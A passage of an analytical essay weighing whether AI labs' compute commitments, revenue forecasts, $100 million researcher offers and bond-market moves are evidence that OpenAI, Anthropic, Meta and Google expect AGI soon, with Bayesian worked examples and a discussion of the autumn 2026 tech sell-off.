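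The forecast may also be deliberately cautious. Investors punish a company that misses its forecasts, especially one preparing to list its shares, and rarely complain when it beats them. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reported that OpenAI's internal target for 2025 revenue was $10 billion, which it beat by about 30 percent. But a company raising money also has a reason to forecast high revenue. Even if OpenAI beat its 2030 forecast by 30 percent too, its revenue would be $455 billion, only slightly above 1 percent of $40 trillion.

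What the $350 billion forecast implies about AGI also depends on whether it is an average or a most likely case. Suppose OpenAI's managers expect $200 billion in 2030 if progress is ordinary and $2 trillion if the automated researcher quickly leads to AGI. If $350 billion is the average, they give the AGI outcome only about an 8 percent chance. But companies often show investors one central scenario. If $350 billion is instead what managers expect from ordinary progress, they could put the chance of AGI at 40 percent and the forecast would be the same.

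OpenAI's planned spending fits a short AGI timeline better than its revenue forecast does. From 2026 to 2030, the company expects to take in $840 billion from customers and spend $856 billion on computing alone. Its existing capital could run out in 2028, the year of its research target, so the plan depends on further investment. A company that believed only its revenue forecast could still spend this much if it expected strong growth after 2030.

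The projections fit less well with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which defines AGI by $100 billion in profits. OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it generates by the end of 2030. The two aren't strictly contradictory, because a system might be capable of earning such profits while the company spends them on more chips.

### Why Amodei won't buy a trillion dollars of compute

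Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying all the computing power it could get if a "country of geniuses" was one to three years away and would be worth trillions.

Amodei answered that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, as Fortune (2026) also reported, so Anthropic had to order computing before it knew whether the growth would continue. If it ordered $1 trillion of computing a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "no hedge on earth" could save it from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the cost of that order.

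Anthropic bought enough computing capacity to support revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and accepted that it might have to turn some customers away. Amodei considered this consistent with his timeline, because the technology could arrive on time even if the revenue came a year late.

Amodei thought a short timeline was about as likely as not, while Zuckerberg's argument for spending works even at odds of one in six. Yet Amodei spent more cautiously, because Anthropic, unlike Meta, could not at the time have survived a $200 billion mistake. Ranking the two men's timelines by how freely they spent could therefore easily put them in the wrong order.

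Later results suggest Amodei was right to be careful. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and quarterly growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). One more quarter of 47 percent growth would bring annualized revenue to about $100 billion, roughly on Amodei's tenfold path. Another year at that quarterly rate would bring it to about $470 billion, less than half of what a $1 trillion order would have required.

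### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic has nevertheless promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. In September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported at least $518 billion over a decade. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explained that the figure of roughly $800 billion that circulated in late October came from outsiders adding up the contracts, because the public prospectus had left the total blank. Anthropic then disclosed $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion eight days later.

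The schedule for the $895.4 billion, worked out from the figures in Infobae, makes the total less startling.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

Even in the heaviest period, Anthropic has promised to spend $116 billion a year on computing, less than an eighth of the $1 trillion a year that Amodei refused to order. In an example he gave Patel, a company that spends $100 billion a year on computing, half of it on serving customers, has revenue of $150 billion. At that ratio, $116 billion of computing would go with $174 billion of revenue, about two and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue rate in the third quarter. If revenue grew by 10 percent a quarter, much more slowly than it has so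 far, Anthropic would reach that level in about two and a half years.

A successful software company could hope for that without AGI, though it could also fail. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argued that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recover its spending, and might struggle if demand for its products is nearly saturated. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again and thought the company would need even more computing power.

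Half of the money is due after 2030, but Anthropic could have agreed to this even if it expects AGI soon. Data centres are long-lived, and a tenant may have to sign a long lease to get one. Managers may also worry little about a payment due in 2040 if they expect their company to be either immensely rich or bankrupt by then.

How Anthropic uses its computing power may reveal more than how much it buys. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent went to serving customers and at least 66 percent to training, research and internal use. Customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, and it took in almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent serving them. The company evidently thought its next models were worth losing some of those sales. That fits its plan of "closing the loop", in which AI improves itself, but it also fits a business whose customers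 pay mainly for the newest model. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

### Why data centres are weak evidence too

Google would have good reason to spend heavily on AI data centres to meet present demand from its cloud customers, even if its leaders did not expect AGI. Its capital spending more than doubled in a year to $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026). Over the same year, its cloud revenue rose 103 percent to $30.7 billion, and that business's profit more than tripled to $11.1 billion.

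Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in that quarter and raised $28.7 billion by issuing debt. But it had $265 billion in cash and securities, so, like Meta, it can afford to build too early.

A company can also rent out chips it doesn't need. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing power from Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and trains models that compete with Claude. Anthropic will also pay Google, another direct competitor, at least $121.3 billion by July 2033. If these suppliers thought the first lab to reach AGI would take everything, they would be selling a rival the means to beat them. Google's shares in Anthropic give it some protection. Still, the deals are easier to understand if both suppliers expect several labs to succeed, or just want the rental income.

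How much a lab could recover by renting out its chips depends partly on the type of chip. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA noted that Google's specialised chips (TPUs) suit fewer users than Nvidia's and are riskier to lease again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). TPUs make up a large part of Anthropic's orders, so Anthropic is more exposed to this risk than a company that buys only Nvidia chips.

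But other companies carry part of that risk. In October 2026 three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will make up the difference between 72.5 percent of the outstanding debt and whatever the equipment sells for. For example, if $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $16.25 billion, and the lenders would lose the other $13.75 billion unless they could recover it from Anthropic. Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares, to cover lease payments.

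The lenders need Anthropic to keep paying rent, which it could do by selling Claude to programmers. Broadcom wants to sell chips and compete with Nvidia. Neither has to believe in AGI, although their money makes Anthropic's expansion possible and adds to the total that people cite as evidence that Anthropic does.

Some of the commitments are also firmer than others. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, according to Infobae. Anthropic can leave the SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice from March 2027.

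Amodei also told Patel that some competitors seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet" and were spending because it "sounds cool". He was criticising rivals he didn't name, so his opinion is weak evidence about any one of them. But if he is right about even one, that company's spending doesn't reflect a careful forecast.

### Which commitments would need a short timeline?

The order that Amodei refused to place would be hard to explain unless a lab's managers expected AI that could earn trillions of dollars almost at once. A lab with $10 billion in revenue that committed to buying $1 trillion of computing a year, starting less than two years later, could not hope to pay for it with ordinary products. The evidence would be strongest if the lab could not cancel the contracts or easily lease the chips to anyone else, and if its own owners bore the loss.

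A lab would also reveal its expectations if it gave up most of its paying customers to free computing power for research. Labs normally divert some computing power from customers to research, since they need new models to keep those customers. But a lab that let its sales collapse would be relying on a breakthrough before its money ran out.

None of the four companies has gone that far in public. OpenAI comes closest. It plans to spend more on computing than it earns for five years, though its present funds may last only two. But the $856 billion is a projection, and OpenAI could cut it if investors refused to provide more money.

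The industry as a whole could reach that point even if no single company does. Amodei estimated that companies were building 10 to 15 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2026 and that the figure was tripling each year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his rough estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, or around 3 percent of world output in 2025. Advertising and cloud profits couldn't cover that, so companies that signed binding contracts that large would have to expect trillions of dollars in AI revenue by the end of the decade.

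Amodei's figures are so far an extrapolation, and the largest buyers' spending is growing more slowly than he assumed. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, quarterly capital spending rose about 2.1-fold at Alphabet and 1.8-fold at Meta. Alphabet has told investors that its spending will "increase significantly" in 2027 but has not yet given a figure.

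## How far should a forecaster update on a large offer?

A large offer is weak evidence of a lab's timeline, but it can still justify a small update. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. A forecaster starts with a prior, the probability they gave a hypothesis before seeing the offer. They then estimate how likely the offer would be if the hypothesis were true, and how likely if it were false. The first estimate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.

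### An illustrative update

Suppose a forecaster sees a 30 percent chance that a lab expects AGI within five years. The lab then offers a researcher $100 million. The forecaster thinks that during an investment boom, a lab has a 60 percent chance of making such an offer if it expects AGI that soon, and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. All these numbers are invented.

Of 1,000 labs like this one, 300 would expect AGI within five years, and 180 of those would make the offer. Of the other 700, 280 would make it. So 180 of the 460 labs that make the offer, or 39 percent, would expect AGI soon. The offer has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the forecaster's estimate from 30 percent to 39 percent.

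The update is small because many labs would make the offer even if they didn't expect AGI. In a market with little money and few bidders, the forecaster might put the chance of such an offer at 30 percent for a lab that expects AGI and 5 percent for one that doesn't. The same offer would then have a likelihood ratio of 6 and raise the estimate to 72 percent.

Labs that expect AGI soon don't always pay this much. An Anthropic co-founder publicly declined to match Meta's pay, according to 宁明亮Seerning, even though Dario Amodei expects AGI soon. The refusal doesn't show that Anthropic thought the price was too high, since co-founder Ben Mann called Meta's offers fairly cheap compared with the value companies create.

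### From the lab's belief to AGI itself

The 39 percent is the chance that the lab expects AGI soon. To estimate whether AGI is near, a forecaster also has to judge how reliable the lab's expectations are. Suppose they think AGI has a 40 percent chance of arriving within five years if the lab expects it, and a 15 percent chance if the lab doesn't. The offer raises their estimate that the lab expects AGI soon by nine points, from 30 to 39 percent, but it raises their estimate that AGI will arrive within five years by only about two points, from 22.5 to 24.8 percent.

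The difference between 40 percent and 15 percent reflects the lab's skill at forecasting. If its expectations were no better than guesses, the two numbers would be equal and the offer would not be evidence about AGI. Nobody can measure this skill well yet, because the dates that Zuckerberg, OpenAI and Amodei have given haven't arrived. The self-driving car companies' missed dates are a reason to keep the difference small, but the labs' access to unreleased models is a reason to keep it above zero.

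If a lab's leader has already announced a short timeline, the offer is only evidence that the leader means it. Suppose the forecaster is 80 percent sure that the leader is sincere. With the same chances of 60 percent and 40 percent, the offer raises this to 86 percent, and the forecaster's estimate for AGI rises from 35 percent to about 36 percent. If the forecaster were already certain, the estimate wouldn't change. Someone who treats Zuckerberg's July 2025 interview and Meta's offers as two separate signs that AGI is near counts much of the same evidence twice.

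### The offers that make the news

Newspapers report the largest offers and rarely mention a lab that paid the usual amount. Suppose five rich companies share the same outlook. In a given year, each has a 30 percent chance of offering someone $100 million if the companies expect AGI soon and a 20 percent chance if they don't. An offer from a company the forecaster chose in advance has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But the chance that at least one of the five makes such an offer is 83 percent if they expect AGI soon and 67 percent if they don't, which gives a ratio of 1.24.

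If the forecaster knows that one company made the offer and the other four didn't, the ratio falls to about 0.88, which is slight evidence against a shared belief in AGI. This matters for the summer of 2025 because the most famous offers all came from Meta.

Some of the reported figures may also be wrong. 宁明亮Seerning mentions a report that the Chinese retailer JD.com offered new graduates 8 million yuan a year. But the essay notes that such numbers come from recruiters and social media and that the companies haven't confirmed them, and it recommends reading the buyers' accounts instead.

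The highest bidder is also likely to be unusually optimistic. In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described this problem in auctions for drilling rights, and economists now call it the winner's curse. Every bidder guesses how much oil is in the ground. Even if the guesses are right on average, the company that guesses highest tends to win, and it has probably guessed too high.

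Suppose five otherwise identical labs put the chance of AGI within five years at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. The lab at 50 percent will bid the most for a researcher, and an observer who treats its view as typical will overestimate the average by 20 points. The highest bidder may also be the lab that has overestimated the researcher, in which case the observer can't infer its timeline from its bid. Or it may have made no mistake, because a researcher can be worth more to a lab that needs to catch up, as Meta did, whereas drilling rights are worth roughly the same to every oil company.

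Several large offers are better evidence than one only if the labs decided on them separately. In the first example, three independent offers with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the forecaster's estimate that the labs expect AGI soon from 30 percent to 59 percent. If two of the labs merely matched the first and would have done so whatever they expected, the estimate should stay at 39 percent. OpenAI's bonuses of August 2025, which followed Meta's recruiting drive, were probably mostly this kind of matching.

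### Pay as a message

A lab may also make a large offer because of what other people will conclude from it. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that a degree can signal ability to employers, even if the course teaches nothing useful, as long as less able students find it harder to complete. Similarly, a large offer is a convincing signal only if it is too expensive for others to imitate.

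Suppose a researcher who wants $100 million would do work worth $80 million to a lab that expects AGI soon and $20 million to a lab that doesn't. Hiring them would cost the first lab a net $20 million and the second a net $80 million. If looking like a leading contender is worth $50 million to either lab, through cheaper funding and easier recruiting, only the first lab will make the offer, so the offer is evidence that the lab expects AGI soon. If that appearance is worth $200 million, both labs will make the offer, so observers can't use it to infer what either lab expects.

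The second case is plausible. At a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 0.01 percent rise in the share price is worth $150 million to shareholders, more than the whole offer.

Meta did little to publicise its offers to investors, and Sam Altman, not Meta, made the $100 million figure famous. Meta may have hoped the offers would attract other researchers, since a few well-known recruits could persuade more people to join a lab whose last model had flopped.

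### What interest rates suggest

Bond prices offer evidence about AGI that doesn't depend on recruiters or reported pay, though they reflect the beliefs of investors, not labs. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that investors who expected AI to transform the economy would drive up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save for afterwards. Either way, borrowers would have to pay more to attract savings. A simple version of the theory is:

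r = ρ + γg + δ

- *r* is the real interest rate.
- *ρ* (rho) is how much people prefer to have things now instead of a year later.
- *g* is the expected growth of consumption per year, and *γ* (gamma) describes how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.
- *δ* (delta) is the annual chance of an event after which money no longer matters, because people are either dead or have everything they want.

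With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1 and growth at 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. A 30 percent chance within five years of an event after which people no longer need money is about 7 percent a year, so it would raise the five-year real rate to about 10 percent. AGI might not be such an event, since people could still need money after it arrives.

Chow and colleagues found that higher growth expectations raised long-term real interest rates, using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reported that the 30-year real rate in the United States was only 1.6 percent in May 2023 and treated this as evidence against AGI arriving soon. In an online post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded more cautiously that either AGI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.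 In March 2026, Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For example, if AI will lead to medical treatments that nobody can buy today, people might save more to afford them. But Chow and colleagues considered models with new goods and still found the link between growth and interest rates.

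A more serious difficulty is that economists can get either high or low interest rates from a reasonable model. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca modelled people competing for wealth because it would determine how much AI labour they controlled. This competition raised one-year interest rates from about 3 percent to between 10 and 16 percent. In his later model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 percent to 11 percent while the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. In that model, the gains can go mainly to people who own risky assets, while those who set the price of safe bonds expect to be worse off. If both models are plausible, neither a low rate nor a high one is strong evidence about AGI.

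### Bond yields when new models appear

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, studied changes in interest rates rather than their level. They measured how yields on US government bonds, the return investors get from buying them, changed from 15 trading days before major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 to 15 trading days after. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. To check whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. For bonds of ten years or more, random dates rarely produced falls as large.

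Under Chow and colleagues' theory, yields would have risen if investors had taken the releases as a sign that AGI was closer. Yields fell instead, which in Andrews and Farboodi's simple model means that investors expected slower growth, thought extreme outcomes less likely, or both.

A later version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), uses 30 release dates up to December 2025 and splits them by whether the median forecast date for AGI on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, moved closer or further away. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the date moved closer and showed no significant change around the other 13. So investors seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction to what the simple theory predicts. Andrews and Farboodi list several possible reasons, including that AI gains may go to wealthy households that save a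 lot, or may make government debt safer, but they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

The choice of releases also affects the result. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added models that anyone can download, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was roughly zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date closer and those that pushed it back. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may care more about who will profit from AI than about when AGI will arrive.

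### Asking people directly

A forecaster can use surveys to learn what researchers believe without inferring it from prices. Chow and colleagues cite one in which 352 AI researchers gave 2061 as their median date for machines outperforming people at every task. A 2022 repeat with 738 respondents gave a date about two years earlier. In another survey, the median AI researcher expected human-level AI before 2050 and the median economist after 2070, but the answers depended on the question's wording. The first two surveys predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what researchers expect now.

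Metaculus forecasts are more current because people can change them at any time. But participants don't bet money, and Andrews and Farboodi expect them to react more slowly than investors. The question in their study also has a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a single system to pass a difficult conversation test, have general robotic abilities and do well in tests of knowledge. A lab could automate most office work without meeting that definition. Some releases that pushed back the predicted date for this question seem to have made forecasters more confident of human-level AI before 2040.

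Forecasters on Metaculus also see news of $100 million offers. If the offers have already influenced their predictions, someone who starts with the Metaculus date and then updates on the offers counts some of the evidence twice.

### Observations that would count for more

An observation is strong evidence that a lab expects AGI soon if a lab that didn't would be much less likely to produce it, even if the observation is rare in either case. The table starts from the same 30 percent prior, and its numbers are again invented.

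| Observation | Chance if the lab expects AGI within five years | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million offer during a boom | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 39% |
| New $100 million offer a year after share prices collapse | 40% | 15% | 2.7 | 53% |
| $100 million in cash for two years' work, with no pay afterwards | 15% | 5% | 3 | 56% |
| $100 million for work that earns nothing unless AGI arrives | 10% | 2% | 5 | 68% |

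The two-year cash offer is informative because the lab can't pay with overpriced shares and isn't paying for work after the two years. A lab might still make such an offer for an ordinary project with a deadline, or to someone who plans to leave and start a company.

A lab's expectations of AGI are easier to infer from an offer when the work would bring no ordinary profit, as with the last offer in the table. An example might be research on controlling systems far more capable than people, if the results had no use in present products. Even such an offer wouldn't prove that the lab expects AGI, because it could also be paying for a better reputation.

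Not seeing such offers is only slight evidence against a short timeline. If a lab that expects AGI soon has a 15 percent chance of making the two-year cash offer and a lab that doesn't has a 5 percent chance, seeing no offer lowers the estimated probability that the lab expects AGI soon from 30 percent to 28 percent.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

A fall in share prices helps a forecaster judge how much large offers reflect belief in AGI rather than cheap financing, because it makes equity and borrowing more expensive without necessarily changing anyone's AGI timeline. By November 25, the Nasdaq-100 had briefly fallen 20 percent below its record close of October 6, 2026, and Anthropic was trading as low as $73.85, 11 percent below its offering price of the week before, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

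The reported causes of the fall in AI stocks had little to do with AGI taking longer. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) described higher interest rates, trouble raising money, and fears that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported that the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave had reached a record. Meanwhile, a mathematician reportedly solved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, which if anything made AI look more capable.

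Inflation was rising and technology companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres, so the higher interest rates aren't a sign that investors had started to expect AGI, either.

The sell-off also shows how much the value of an offer can change without any change in a lab's beliefs. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after November 5, according to The Paypers (2026). On those estimates, a fixed stake in the company would have lost 35 to 40 percent of its value in about a month.

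One essay predicts that star researchers' pay will follow the cash available to the companies hiring them, and will adjust faster if four things happen in the same quarter: capital spending starts to shrink, free cash flow stays negative, technology companies issue less debt, and lenders demand higher returns. By late November, lenders were already nervous and free cash flow had turned negative at Meta and Alphabet, but both companies were still increasing their capital spending. If all four conditions were met and a lab kept making $100 million cash offers, cheap money would no longer explain them. A wish to impress investors would also be a weaker explanation, since investors had begun to punish heavy spending.

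It is too early to run this test. Researchers hired in 2025 often have four-year contracts, so their pay could stay high whatever their employers now think, and only new offers count as evidence. Start-ups can also still raise money, so researchers have them as an alternative. Newcomer's *VC Funding Keeps Flowing* reported that private valuations hadn't yet fallen, and one founder estimated that a slump has to last about nine months before venture investors change their behaviour. Nine months from October 2026 would be the summer of 2027.

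Pay can also rise in a slump for reasons unrelated to AGI. According to Mint's *Nvidia faces talent exodus risk after Huang's exit*, the chipmaker Nvidia brought raises and extra stock grants forward to December 2026 while its shares were falling. It was trying to keep engineers after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left, though it soon rehired him.

Anthropic's accounts could mislead a forecaster in a similar way. The company spent $1.711 billion on staff in its latest reported quarter, nearly two thirds of it in stock, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). That figure will probably jump in the last quarter of 2026, when the company records the delayed cost of its stock units. A forecaster could easily mistake the increase for a pay rise during a sell-off.
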